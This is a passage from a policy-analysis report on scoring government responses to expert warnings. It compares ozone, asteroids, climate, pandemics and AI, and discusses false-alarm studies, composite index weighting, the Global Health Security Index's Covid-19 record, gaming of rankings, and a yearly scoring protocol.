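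The actual share was 63 out of 69, or 91 percent. Policies tend to be introduced close together, which would lower the 77 percent, but a match in timing is only modest evidence that a particular policy caused a drop. Comparing a country with similar ones gives stronger evidence that something unusual happened there. In Britain's electricity sector, for example, emissions fell sharply in 2015 and 2016, after the government set a minimum carbon price in 2013. Other researchers had already traced much of that fall to the price, but Stechemesser and colleagues point out that the government had also subsidised renewables, tightened pollution standards and announced the end of coal power.

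Britain also shows that governments can adopt climate policies without greatly reducing emissions. Its governments passed measures for every part of the economy, but INET Oxford's *Our Climate Policy Explorer shows which climate policies have succeeded* reports no large drop in emissions outside electricity.

How well a type of law works depends on the setting. Where bans and phase-outs of fossil-fuel heating coincided with a large drop in emissions from buildings, the drop averaged about 13 percent for bans alone and 32 percent for bans combined with other policies. Taxes worked about as well alone as in combination. In developing countries, carbon pricing did not consistently cut emissions from electricity, partly because prices were too low, according to the OECD's *What works groundbreaking evaluation on the effectiveness of climate policies* (2025). Evaluators therefore can't predict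 what a law will achieve by grading its wording, coverage and penalties.

Any record of government responses should track the adoption of policies separately from their effects. The number of climate policies rose steadily in all four sectors studied from 1998 to 2022, so a measure based on adoption would have shown constant improvement. Yet global emissions from fossil fuels were still rising in 2025. If every country in the study matched the average successful emissions cut once in each sector before 2030, that would close only 26 percent of the emissions gap.

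The study's search for drops in emissions begins in 2000, so it can't date the first effect. The economist Julius Andersson found that Sweden's fuel taxes, mainly the carbon tax it introduced in 1991, cut transport emissions by about 11 percent in an average year. That puts the first measured effect in the 1990s, though only for transport in a small country.

### Pandemics: money after each outbreak

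In 1992 a committee of the US Institute of Medicine, led by the Nobel laureate Joshua Lederberg and the virologist Robert Shope, published *Emerging Infections*. It warned that new diseases would keep appearing and that the country was poorly equipped to detect them. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published a plan in 1994 and began a surveillance programme with state health departments in 1995.

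Governments took 13 years to adopt the first binding rule. In 2005, members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted revised International Health Regulations, which require governments to report dangerous outbreaks quickly and to build the laboratories and surveillance to detect them. The regulations set no penalty for governments that fail to comply. Governments had been discussing a revision since 1995, and the SARS outbreak of 2003 prompted them to finish it. They had until June 2012 to build the required systems, but only about a fifth of countries reported that they had done so.

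Experts repeatedly warned of a pandemic. In 2007 researchers in Hong Kong wrote that the SARS-like viruses in horseshoe bats, together with the custom of eating exotic mammals in southern China, were a "time bomb". In September 2019, about three months before doctors in Wuhan noticed the first Covid-19 cases, a board set up by the WHO and the World Bank complained of a "cycle of panic and neglect".

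American budgets fit that description closely.

| Outbreak | Emergency money from Congress | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Bird flu, 2005–06 | About $6 billion | Most of it was one-off spending on vaccines and antiviral drugs |
| Swine flu, 2009 | $7.65 billion | The national stockpile gave out most of its N95 masks, and officials never fully replaced them |
| Ebola, 2014 | $5.4 billion | By early 2018 the CDC was preparing to scale back its overseas work from 49 countries to 10 |

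Regular funding shrank between emergencies. The CDC's main preparedness grant to the states fell 28 percent, from about $940 million in 2002, just after the anthrax attacks, to $675 million in 2020. Adjusted for inflation, it fell by about half. A similar programme for hospitals fell from $515 million in 2004 to $276 million in 2020.

A scorer would have concluded that the US took pandemics very seriously by looking only at 2006, 2009 or 2014, and the opposite by looking only at 2018. The average budget over ten or more years is a better measure than any single year's, because laboratories and trained staff need funding every year.

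It is hard to show that this spending made anyone safer. The Global Health Security Index ranked the US the best-prepared country in 2019, and more than a million Americans then died of Covid-19. Earlier public funding for coronavirus and mRNA research helped companies produce vaccines within a year, although much of that research had other purposes. South Korea rewrote its emergency testing rules after a MERS outbreak in 2015 and was testing on a large scale within weeks in 2020. This preparation worked, but the government was reacting to an outbreak at home rather than a warning.

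The pattern returned after Covid-19. Congress raised the CDC's grant to $735 million in 2023, which was still less than in 2002 even before adjusting for inflation. In August 2025 the US health department cancelled 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth almost $500 million. The WHO had already cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion when the US left the organisation in January 2026. Some new money has come under a different heading, including £165 million for biosecurity in the British government's AI security package of October 2026.

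### How the starting point changes the result

The table gives the number of years from the warning to each step. "Already" means the step came before the warning or in the same year.

| Danger and starting point | Acknowledgement | Dedicated money | Binding rule | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone, from 1974 | 1 | 2 | 4 in the US, 13 by treaty | About 20 |
| Asteroids, from 1992 | Already | 6 | 13 | 10 |
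| Climate, from 1965 | Already | 13 | 25 in Finland, 32 by treaty | About 30 in Sweden, none yet worldwide |
| Climate, from 1988 | Already | Already | 2 in Finland, 9 by treaty | Under 10 in Sweden, none yet worldwide |
| Pandemics, from 1992 | 2 | 3 | 13 | None established |
| AI, from 2023 | Already | Already | 1 | None established after 3 |
| AI, from 2015 | 6 | 8 | 9 | None established after 11 |
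| AI, from 1951 | 70 | 72 | 73 | None established after 75 |

The British government acknowledged the risk from AI in its national AI strategy of September 2021, saying it took the long-term risk of "non-aligned" artificial general intelligence seriously. In early 2023, the US National Science Foundation started a $20 million programme on safe AI systems. The EU adopted binding rules in 2024 with the AI Act.

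The AI rows in the table cover the same events and differ only in the year they count from. AI got a binding rule the fastest of the five risks when counted from the pause letter and the extinction statement, but by far the slowest when counted from Alan Turing's prediction in 1951. The 2015 row starts from an open letter published by the Future of Life Institute that January, in which Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell and thousands of others called for research on making AI safe and beneficial. AI looks unremarkable from that date. It got a binding rule faster than asteroids or pandemics did, but took longer than all four other risks to get an acknowledgement.

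The measured response time for climate depends almost as much on the starting year. Climate is the standard example of governments ignoring scientists if the count starts in 1965. With a 1988 start, though, Finland took two years to pass a binding rule, half as long as the US took to regulate spray cans.

The best way to limit this problem is to measure the time to each step from the first prominent warning that called for it. Neither the 1965 climate report nor the 2015 AI letter called on governments to restrict anyone, so the time to a binding rule should run from 1988 for climate and 2023 for AI. The 2015 letter did call for research, so the time to dedicated research money for AI can fairly run from 2015. That interval is eight years, longer than for ozone, asteroids or pandemics.

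Ozone, asteroids and pandemics each took exactly 13 years to reach a binding rule or treaty. This is a coincidence, and it is misleading because the rules differed in strength. The Montreal Protocol made countries cut production of ozone-depleting chemicals and restricted trade with countries outside the treaty. The asteroid law gave one agency a target but no money, and most countries failed to meet the duties set by the health regulations. Any comparison of these intervals should therefore include a grade for each rule.

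The one-year gap for AI, counted from 2023, also makes governments look more responsive than they were. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, two years before the pause letter, although legislators added the duties for the most powerful models later. And it matters which government acts. The first binding rule on CFCs came from the US, then the largest producer. Most of the leading AI companies are American too, but the US still has no federal law on the safety of their most powerful models.

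## What past warnings can and cannot show about AI

Scientists were right when they warned about CFCs, carbon dioxide and pandemics, and large asteroids do hit the Earth. People remember these warnings partly because they were sound, which makes them a poor guide to whether the warnings about AI are sound. They can show how long governments take to respond to a real danger, but not how often experts who predict a disaster are wrong.

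### The warnings nobody remembers

The table divides 1,000 invented expert warnings by whether they were right and whether governments acted on them.

| | Governments acted | Governments did not act | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning was right | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Warning was wrong | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

The CIA's *On Warning* describes how, after a surprise, people search the records to find out whether anyone had warned the officials in charge. That search finds the 40 correct warnings that governments ignored, but nobody holds an inquiry into the 810 mistaken warnings they also ignored. Someone who read only the inquiries would conclude that ignored warnings are usually right, when fewer than 5 percent of them were. That reader would also miss that these governments were fairly good at telling correct warnings from mistaken ones, acting on 60 percent of the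 correct warnings and 10 percent of the mistaken ones.

A reader of The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Cultivating Cassandras* imagined one person writing a blog for every major city, each forecasting an economic collapse. A few of the forecasts would come true, but that person would deserve no credit.

Defenders of warnings can also pick examples that favour their case. *Climate and nature emergency* argues that scientists' joint warnings about the environment have a good track record because nobody has shown any of them to be a false alarm. That may be true, but these are related warnings from neighbouring fields, so they provide little evidence about warnings in general. Sceptics who list old panics about trains and computers make the same mistake in reverse by picking technologies that turned out fairly safe.

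Governments can have good reason to act on warnings even when few prove correct. In the example, if prevention worked, acting on all 850 neglected warnings would be worthwhile if each disaster cost more than about 21 times as much as acting on one warning (850 ÷ 40). A poor track record is therefore a better argument against an expensive request, such as a moratorium, than against a cheap one, such as incident reporting.

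The track record of past warnings does not help in judging warnings of human extinction. If such a warning proved correct, nobody would be left to record it, so survivors would find only mistaken and undecided warnings whether the danger had been small or large. Smaller failures of the same kind, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, leave a record that people can study.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

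The most thorough check of supposed false alarms is Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013). They searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", and interviewed people from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases in which someone had claimed that a government regulated a risk that wasn't real. Most of the cases came from four sources.

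They accepted a case as a false alarm only if authorities had acted against the suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67 percent or more) that the risk did not exist. For that evidence, they relied first on international scientific panels, then on national bodies, and on individual journal articles only if neither had reviewed the subject. They usually rejected the claim of a false alarm when experts disagreed.

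| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Damage to the ozone layer |
| Scientists had not settled the question | 32 | Mobile phones |
| No government regulated it | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only some of the harms | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing the risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

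The other three genuine false alarms were about swine flu in 1976, the safety of irradiated food for consumers, and the crop disease southern corn leaf blight.

About 5 percent of the accusations held up (4 out of 88), but this doesn't measure how many regulations were unnecessary. Critics of regulation might have picked bad examples and missed better ones. The result also depends heavily on the 32 undecided cases. If all of them turned out to be harmless things that governments had regulated, the total would rise from 4 to 36, or 41 percent.

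The study also doesn't count mistaken warnings that governments sensibly ignored. The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism was wrong, but no government restricted the vaccine, so the claim falls outside the study's definition. Hansen and Tickner conclude that the fear of false alarms is "misplaced". Their evidence better supports the narrower conclusion that people who complain about unnecessary regulation have few solid examples of it.

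The swine flu case shows that a warning can be wrong and still deserve action. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new flu strain similar to the one that killed tens of millions in 1918, and one died. President Gerald Ford asked for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country, and the money was approved about four months after the outbreak. This was a false alarm, yet it got a faster response than the real dangers of ozone depletion, asteroids and pandemics in general, for which governments took two years or more to find dedicated money. However, the swine flu threat seemed imminent, and a vaccine was a familiar product.

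The epidemic never came. By mid-December officials had received reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, six of them fatal. The syndrome was more common among vaccinated people, and the government suspended the programme after vaccinating 40 million people.

The 1957 flu pandemic had cost the US about $7 billion. Ignoring side effects, spending $135 million on a vaccine that could prevent a loss of that size was worthwhile if the chance of such a pandemic was above about 2 percent (135 ÷ 7,000). It is fairer to criticise officials for how they chose, because the committee never properly discussed one adviser's suggestion to make the vaccine but store it until the virus spread.

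Any count of false alarms may be too high, because a successfully prevented disaster can look like a false alarm. In the invented example, governments acted on 150 dangers, of which 60 were real. If they had prevented all 60 disasters, none of the 150 dangers would have done any harm, and a careless observer would count 150 false alarms instead of 90. People still argue about whether the millennium bug was a false alarm, because computers mostly kept working in January 2000 after programmers had spent years repairing them.

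Hansen and Tickner's method largely avoids the problem, because they ask whether the subject of a warning was dangerous rather than whether harm followed. Scientists can test saccharin in a laboratory whether or not it carries a warning label. Swine flu caused no epidemic anywhere in the world that winter, so a vaccination campaign that reached a fifth of Americans can't explain why there was none. The equivalent check for AI is to study systems without the safeguard, either by removing it in a properly sealed test or by using models whose developers never added it. The second option is unavailable if every developer adopts the safeguard.

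### Judging a warning before the outcome is known

Richard Clarke, a former head of counterterrorism at the White House, and R. P. Eddy, who runs an intelligence firm, published a checklist for potential disasters in their book *Warnings* (2017). They call it the Cassandra Coefficient, after the Trojan princess whose true prophecies nobody believed. According to The Washington Times (2017), it has 24 factors in four groups, and the user rates each group high, medium, low or absent. The groups cover:

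- the warning, including whether the danger is unprecedented, or too large or complex for people to accept easily
- the decision-makers, including whether anyone is clearly responsible and can understand the evidence
- the person giving the warning, who should be a recognised expert with data and no history of predicting disasters
- the critics, including whether they dispute the data or simply dismiss the warning

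It is unclear what the checklist measures. Clarke told Big Think that it helps to tell "who's right and who's Chicken Little", but The Washington Times describes it as a way to estimate whether decision-makers will accept a warning. Many of the factors suit only the second purpose. For example, a president with other plans is more likely to ignore a warning, but those plans have no bearing on whether the warning is correct.

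Clarke and Eddy built the checklist from correct warnings that people had ignored, which are in the top right cell of the table. If 80 percent of the 40 people who gave those warnings were stubborn experts with a lot of data, and so were 80 percent of the 810 people who gave mistaken warnings, these traits would not help tell the two groups apart.

No one seems to have properly tested the checklist on a mixture of correct and mistaken warnings. The closest attempt is Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2018), which applied it to the warnings about Bernard Madoff's investment fraud. The review scored the person giving the warning high, the decision-makers moderate, and the warning and the critics low, so it would have given the case fairly low priority. This is a poor result, because Clarke and Eddy had used the Madoff case to help build the checklist. The reviewer expected them to disagree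 with some of the ratings, which suggests that two users could easily reach different scores. Several other warnings got only a "maybe", including the old joke about the dangers of dihydrogen monoxide (water).

The book's chapter on the Fukushima nuclear disaster contains a more useful comparison. Many people apparently warned that Japan's tsunami defences were inadequate, and at least one of them persuaded the operators of a nuclear site to protect it. Since the danger was the same, the people or the circumstances must explain the different outcomes. The only difference the reviewer could find was that the successful person seemed more confident, or perhaps louder.

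Clarke and Eddy included AI among their open cases and asked whether Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has spent a career warning about superintelligence, was a modern Cassandra. Their checklist gives different results depending on which warner is scored. Yudkowsky meets the requirement of feeling personally responsible, but not the requirement of never having predicted a disaster before. Geoffrey Hinton, who raised the alarm publicly only in 2023, fits both better. The critics' score also depends on who is chosen, since Jensen Huang simply put the risk at zero while Narayanan and Kapoor published a long argument. Anyone using the checklist on AI should score several warners and critics and report the range.

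In 2010, Christoph Meyer, Florian Otto, John Brante and Chiara De Franco published a model of when warnings about war persuade people. Meier (2010) passed on their summary of it in *Recasting the Warning-Response Problem*. Meyer and his colleagues argued that other researchers had concentrated on better prediction and neglected how officials notice a warning, accept it, give it priority and respond. They also thought that many judgements about prevention suffer from hindsight bias and overlook its drawbacks, such as money diverted from other uses and the new risks that an intervention can create.

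Meyer, De Franco and Otto examined how three governments and three international organisations received warnings about Rwanda in 1994, Darfur in 2003, Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014. Meyer (2020) reported in *Warning About Conflicts and Pandemics* that accounts of failures to heed warnings tend to exaggerate how many real warnings there were and underestimate how hard it is to persuade officials. The most effective warners had a good professional record, were willing to take professional risks, had earned decision-makers' personal trust, understood their priorities and shared their broad political outlook.

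This is much better evidence than the checklist has, but all four wars happened, so the research can't show whether the same traits also make mistaken warnings persuasive. Most of them probably do, since only a good record has much to do with being right. The finding about trust fits the Canadian surveys, in which links with researchers predicted whether officials used research, and it is another reason not to infer much from a government's silence after an open letter.

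*How to warn*, by Meyer and Otto, distinguishes signs of trouble from warnings. Turing's 1951 prediction was at most a sign, which is another reason not to measure response times from it.

Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, proposes grading warnings by degree on three separate points: whether the analysis was clear and timely, whether the warning reached the right people, and how receptive they were. This could stop a scorer from blaming a minister for a report that never left the department. Ikani applies the method to Covid-19 in Britain, Russian interference in the 2016 US election and the annexation of Crimea, using 23 public records. These cases illustrate the method but do not test it, and all three are surprises that happened.

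### What makes AI hard to compare

The chemistry of CFCs did not change in the 13 years between the first warning and the Montreal Protocol, but AI changes so quickly that a request can be out of date before anyone answers it. The pause letter of March 2023 set its limit at GPT-4, and companies passed that limit long ago. Two years could be quick for a legislature but still long enough for companies to release several generations of models. A scorer should therefore record both the number of years between a request and the response and the number of major models the leading companies released in that time.

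Some of the people warning about AI also build it. Molina and Rowland, who warned about CFCs, didn't sell them, and DuPont, which did, opposed regulation for a decade. With AI, the same company may issue a warning, suggest the remedy, carry it out and lobby over the law. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial making the common complaint that such warnings help technology firms, and replies that the editorial dismissed leading scientists without comparable expertise of its own. It makes sense to score requests from executives, employees and independent scientists separately, so that a company meeting its own request doesn't count as a response to its critics.

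Expert disagreement makes it harder to choose a date from which to measure the response. For ozone, a federal task force agreed within a year that there was cause for concern, and later measurements settled most of the argument. AI has no similar date. Surveys also can't easily show who should have acted. Saeri and colleagues asked experts how responsible different groups were for each risk, but did not separate who could act from who should act.

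AI risk also has no agreed physical quantity to track, whereas scientists can measure chlorine in the air, count the asteroids they have found and estimate tonnes of carbon dioxide. Computing power measures the size of a training run, not how dangerous the model is. A rise in reported incidents may mean more accidents or better reporting, and a safety test may stop being informative once models can recognise it. Pandemic preparedness is the closest comparison, but the index that ranked the US first in 2019, shortly before its poor response to COVID-19, is a reason not to trust a composite score for AI. A government could therefore respond well for years and still show no measured effect.

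### Choosing cases before looking at how they ended

Better comparisons are possible if researchers fix their rules first:

1. Write down what counts as a case. One definition would be a public warning by recognised experts that a danger could kill at least 10,000 people, with a checkable request to a government.
2. Find the cases in a source that someone compiled before the outcomes were known, such as every national academy report or legislative hearing from a particular decade.
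3. Take all the cases in that source, or a random sample. Keep the mistaken and undecided warnings.
4. Ask the same questions about each one. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* did this with its case studies, starting with the date of the first credible scientific warning and what the authorities then did or failed to do.
5. Decide in advance who will judge whether the warning was right, by what standard of evidence, and after how many years.
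6. Have people grade the warning from documents of the time, with the later history removed. This won't work for famous cases, because the graders will recognise them.
7. Publish the full list, including the cases that spoil the pattern.

These rules would have excluded most of the studies above and ruled out treating ozone, asteroids, climate and pandemics as a representative sample. Adding a famous mistake, the 1976 swine flu programme, to these four famous successes would help, but the cases would still be chosen by their outcomes.

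Random samples of warnings need to be large. If 5 percent of warnings are right, a sample of 40 would contain two correct ones on average, and about 13 percent of such samples would contain none (0.95⁴⁰). An easier design is to compare the traits of 50 correct warnings and 50 mistaken ones. This could properly test Clarke and Eddy's checklist, with graders who don't know which warnings were correct, but it could not show how often warnings are right, because the researchers would have chosen equal numbers of correct and mistaken ones.

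## Combining the measures into one judgement

Applying these methods to a government produces separate results for what ministers said, what parliament passed, what it paid for and what officials enforced. Journalists and funders will want one number, but statisticians have long disagreed about whether to give them one. A standard guide to the problem is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), which the OECD produced with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

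A single score attracts press coverage, and the public can follow it from year to year more easily than twenty separate ones. But somebody has to decide how much each part counts, and a good total can hide a serious failing. The handbook does not settle whether measures should be combined. It treats a composite score as a way to start a discussion and warns policymakers against drawing simple conclusions from the total.

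### Choosing the weights

The OECD handbook calls weights "essentially value judgements", whatever method produces them. That includes the equal weights used in most composite scores. If a scorer has ten indicators of speech and two of enforcement, which is likely because speeches are easy to find, equal weights give speech 83 percent of the total weight. Averaging within each group first would fix that, but it is only appropriate if speech matters as much as enforcement. Overlapping indicators can also count the same action twice, since a minister who announces a new budget in a speech could earn points for both speech and money.

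Another method is to ask experts to divide 100 points among the indicators. This works for up to about a dozen indicators, but with more, people start to contradict themselves. Experts may also give the most points to whatever they think the government has neglected, which measures urgency rather than importance.

The choice of weights can change the results a good deal. In the handbook's worked example, an index of technological achievement in 23 countries, South Korea ranks fifth with equal weights but second when the weights come from comparing the indicators in pairs. The Netherlands falls from sixth to eleventh.

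### Adding up the same scores in different ways

Suppose a scorer grades four kinds of evidence, each on its own scale from 0 to 5. The response level is different because it covers one request at a time. Government A gets 5 for speech, 2 for law, 1 for money and 1 for enforcement. Government B gets 3 for enforcement and 2 for each of the others.

| Rule | How it works | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
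| Average | Add the four scores and divide by four | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Geometric mean | Multiply the four scores and take the fourth root | 1.78 | 2.21 |
| Minimum | Take the lowest score | 1 | 2 |

The two governments have the same average score, but only if the measures are weighted equally. If speech counts for 40 percent and the others for 20 percent each, A scores higher, 2.8 to 2.2. If speech counts for 10 percent and the others for 30 percent each, B scores higher, 2.3 to 1.7.

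Averaging makes sense for things that can replace each other. A university can hire the same researcher with money from either of two foundations, so their grants can be combined. A minister's speech may help a law pass, but it can't replace inspecting a model or stopping a release. Speech also takes the least effort of the four, so letting it offset enforcement rewards governments for talking. Government B could stop enforcing its laws altogether and still keep its average of 2.25 by raising its speech score from 2 to 5.

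The geometric mean allows some trade-off but penalises imbalance, which makes it better for comparing whole programmes. It also gives a government more reason to fix its weakest area. If A raised enforcement from 1 to 2, its geometric mean would rise by 19 percent, compared with 11 percent for raising law from 2 to 3. The average would rise by the same amount either way. But a single 0 makes the whole result 0, so a government that lacks only enforcement would score the same as one that has done nothing.

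The minimum is best for judging whether the whole arrangement could work, since inspectors need both a law and a budget. But it doesn't reflect progress on the other measures, so A could raise its law and money scores to 4 and still score 1 overall.

Both kinds of mean also treat the scores as quantities, although scores like these are only ranks. To avoid this when ranking governments, a scorer can count the measures on which each one does better. B beats A on money and enforcement, loses on speech and ties on law, so B ranks higher. The Marquis de Condorcet proposed this rule for elections in 1785, and knew that it could produce a cycle. In one example with 60 votes, the first candidate beats the second by 33 to 27, the second beats the third by 42 to 18, and the third beats the first by 35 to 25. A scorer who finds a cycle should report that there is no clear order.

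It is usually better to publish the table of separate scores. If an editor insists on a single headline number, the lowest score, labelled with what it measures ("1, for money and enforcement"), is harder to misread than a combined score of 2.25.

### How a famous readiness score did in a real pandemic

The Global Health Security (GHS) Index is the best test of whether a readiness score predicts performance, because a pandemic began within months of its publication in October 2019. The index scored 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The United States ranked first and the United Kingdom second, according to the index's own later account of its revisions.

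The American total of 83.5 out of 100 concealed some very low scores. The US scorecard, the GHS Index's *United States*, shows 100 for emergency planning but 0 for exercising those plans. The GHS Index's *The U.S. and COVID-19*, a statement from the first months of the pandemic, noted that the US had also scored 0 for public confidence in government and ranked 175th for access to healthcare. It said the country's top rank did "not indicate that the country is adequately prepared". Using each country's lowest score as its total would have exposed these weaknesses, but would not have made a useful ranking. The worldwide average for exercising plans was only 16, so a great many countries probably scored 0 and would have tied.

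Early research suggested that the index was worse than useless. Prasiska, Osei and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Health Security Index and Its Role in Shaping National COVID‑19*, reviewed 12 studies of deaths. Seven found that countries with higher scores had more deaths, three found fewer and three found no clear relation. (One study is in two of these groups, because the relation reversed during the pandemic.)

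But high-scoring countries tend to be rich, and rich countries have older people and count their deaths more completely. Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, corrected for both in 183 countries:

1. They used estimates of excess deaths, meaning deaths above the normal number, whether or not a doctor had recorded COVID-19 as the cause.
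2. They calculated how many people would have died in each country if every age group had died at the American rate.
3. They divided the first number by the second, so that a ratio above 1 meant a country had done worse than the US for its age structure.

Before the age correction, the correlation between scores and excess deaths was +0.11, too weak to distinguish from zero. After the correction it was −0.39, so better-prepared countries tended to have fewer excess deaths. This correlation remained after adjusting for national income.

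A second study led by Ledesma, *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, found the same reversal in deaths 300 days after each country's first case. Each 10 percent rise in the index score was associated with 3 percent more reported deaths. This became 7 percent fewer deaths after a correction for missing data, and 10 percent fewer after a further correction for age, though only the last figure approached statistical significance. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that the correlation between index scores and death rates also changed over time. Across the larger EU countries and the UK, it was +0.52 early in the pandemic, absent by the end of 2020 and −0.55 by July 2021.

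The age-adjusted result gives the GHS Index only limited support. A correlation of −0.39 accounts for only about 15 percent of the differences between countries, and it disappeared when Ledesma and colleagues used estimates of excess deaths from the World Health Organization or *The Economist* instead. According to the GHS Index, the research team also included staff of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helps to produce the index. The US, which the index ranked first, still came 41st of 57 high-income countries on age-adjusted deaths.

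The index may also be measuring wealth and competent government more than preparation for outbreaks. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, studied 59 countries. Across the whole group, countries with higher scores had fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, but this mostly didn't hold within the advanced economies or within the emerging ones. The score was therefore a poor guide to which of two similar countries would do better, though this doesn't prove that preparation was useless, because a weak relation is hard to detect in small groups.

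The experts who set the GHS Index's original weights gave less weight to health systems and to the "risk environment", which covers matters such as effective government and social inequality. The risk environment turned out to be the category most strongly related to deaths. The index has used equal weights since 2021, and its *Methodology* warns against treating it as a prediction.

Nobody can yet run such a test on an AI readiness score, because no AI disaster has struck many countries at once. A high score would therefore show what a government has in place, but not that its citizens are safe. Scores for AI companies also disagree with each other. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Meta 21 percent and Google DeepMind 20 percent, while the website AI Lab Watch gave Meta 5 percent and Google DeepMind 20 percent. The AI Safety Index also ranked Google DeepMind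 higher than Meta. The first score covers only the companies' written frameworks, while the other two include more of what the companies do.

### When institutions learn the scoring rules

The World Bank's *Doing Business* report, first published in 2004, ranked countries by how easy their rules made it to run a company. Governments cared a lot about their rank. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, set a target of 50th place, according to VoxEU's *The demise of Doing Business*, and more than 60 countries had government units dedicated to moving up the ranking, according to a count cited by Econlib.

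Some of that effort probably produced better rules. But the World Bank's ranking assessed regulations without considering their effect in practice, as The Tico Times' *Doing Business* (2015) pointed out, so a government could rise by changing a text that officials ignored. Shmulyan (2021) found that Russia's rank had improved enormously while other indicators of its business conditions got worse. Problems can also come from the scorers. According to Good Authority, the Bank ended the report in September 2021 after irregularities in the data for China, Saudi Arabia, Azerbaijan and the United Arab Emirates, and an investigation into alleged misconduct by its officials.

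An AI company can game a score in much the same way by publishing a safety framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* graded 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, and they scored between 8 and 34 percent, with a median of 18. All 12 companies would pass if the indicator only recorded whether a framework exists. A government can rename an existing cybersecurity programme "AI safety" and appear to have started a new one. Either can also announce a plan the week before the scorer's deadline and drop it the week after.

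Four defences help, though each has a cost:

- Fixed indicators stop scorers from changing the test to suit a favourite. They also tell institutions exactly what to game, so it is worth drawing a few "met" entries at random each year and investigating them much more thoroughly.
- Archived wording exposes promises that an institution has weakened and programmes it has renamed. Someone has to save the documents before they change.
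- A lag before scoring shows whether an announcement led to anything, such as whether an auditor hired just before a deadline has begun work. The price is that the results are always a few months old.
- Independent double grading makes it harder for one person's sympathies, or pressure from a funder, to move a score. It roughly doubles the work, and it fails if both graders share the same sympathies.

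### Scoring work that governments keep secret

Governments have good reasons to classify some tests of AI models, such as tests of whether a model can help someone make biological weapons. The GHS Index has a similar problem with secrecy because it uses only public sources, and it acknowledges that this underestimates countries that keep sensitive biosecurity rules private.

When the evidence is secret, the scorer should report a range from "absent" (0) to "fully done" (5). Entering 0 would treat secrecy as inaction, and accepting an official's assurance would let any government claim the top score. If government A's enforcement consisted entirely of classified tests, its enforcement score would be 0 to 5 and its average 2.0 to 3.25. Its minimum would be 0 to 1, because it scores 1 for money. The midpoint of a range shouldn't go into the table, because readers will mistake this guess for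 a finding.

Public evidence can narrow the range. If a parliamentary committee with access to secret material confirms that the tests took place, that rules out "absent". Some requests, such as one to publish test results, don't need a range because secret tests cannot meet them. The response level should stay at whatever the public documents support, with the range beside it. Otherwise a government could reach level 5, which requires that outsiders can confirm compliance, without letting any outsider check.

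### A protocol to run each year

A yearly record is useful only if the years are comparable, but indicators will need to change as AI does. The GHS Index handles this by "backscoring", which means applying new questions to earlier years. When it added 31 questions in 2021, it recalculated the 2019 scores using information that had been public at the time. The 2026 edition on African countries had to use a cruder method for 12 questions that changed after research had begun, which is a good reason to allow changes only at the start of a round.

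The dates and thresholds below are proposals, and two or three people could follow them for a handful of governments and companies.

1. In January, publish the list of requests, addressees and indicators for the year, with the evidence that would count as met, partly met or unmet. Save a dated copy of every law, policy and promise on the list.
2. Use official records first: parliamentary transcripts for speech, enacted texts for law, appropriations and agency accounts for money, published cases for enforcement, and databases and tax returns for grants. Label anything that rests on press reports or unnamed sources.
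3. Score the position on 31 December, but wait until 1 April to begin. Use documents published by 31 March, and give no credit for a measure that its owner has dropped by then.
4. Have two coders score every entry separately. Neither should work for an addressee or take its money, and ideally one of them doubts the warnings. Before they start, they should reach a Krippendorff's alpha of at least 0.80 on a trial sample.
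5. Ask a third person to settle disagreements, and keep the original scores.
6. Write "unknown" where evidence is missing and a range where the work is secret.
7. In May, give each addressee two weeks to correct errors of fact, with documents. Publish every correction that changes a score.
8. In June, publish the full table beside the previous year's, with the coders' names and funding. Name each addressee's lowest score and leave out the average.
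9. Change an indicator only in January, and publish the reason. Score that year under both the old and new versions, then rescore earlier years using only documents that existed at the time. If that is impossible, start a new series and mark the break.
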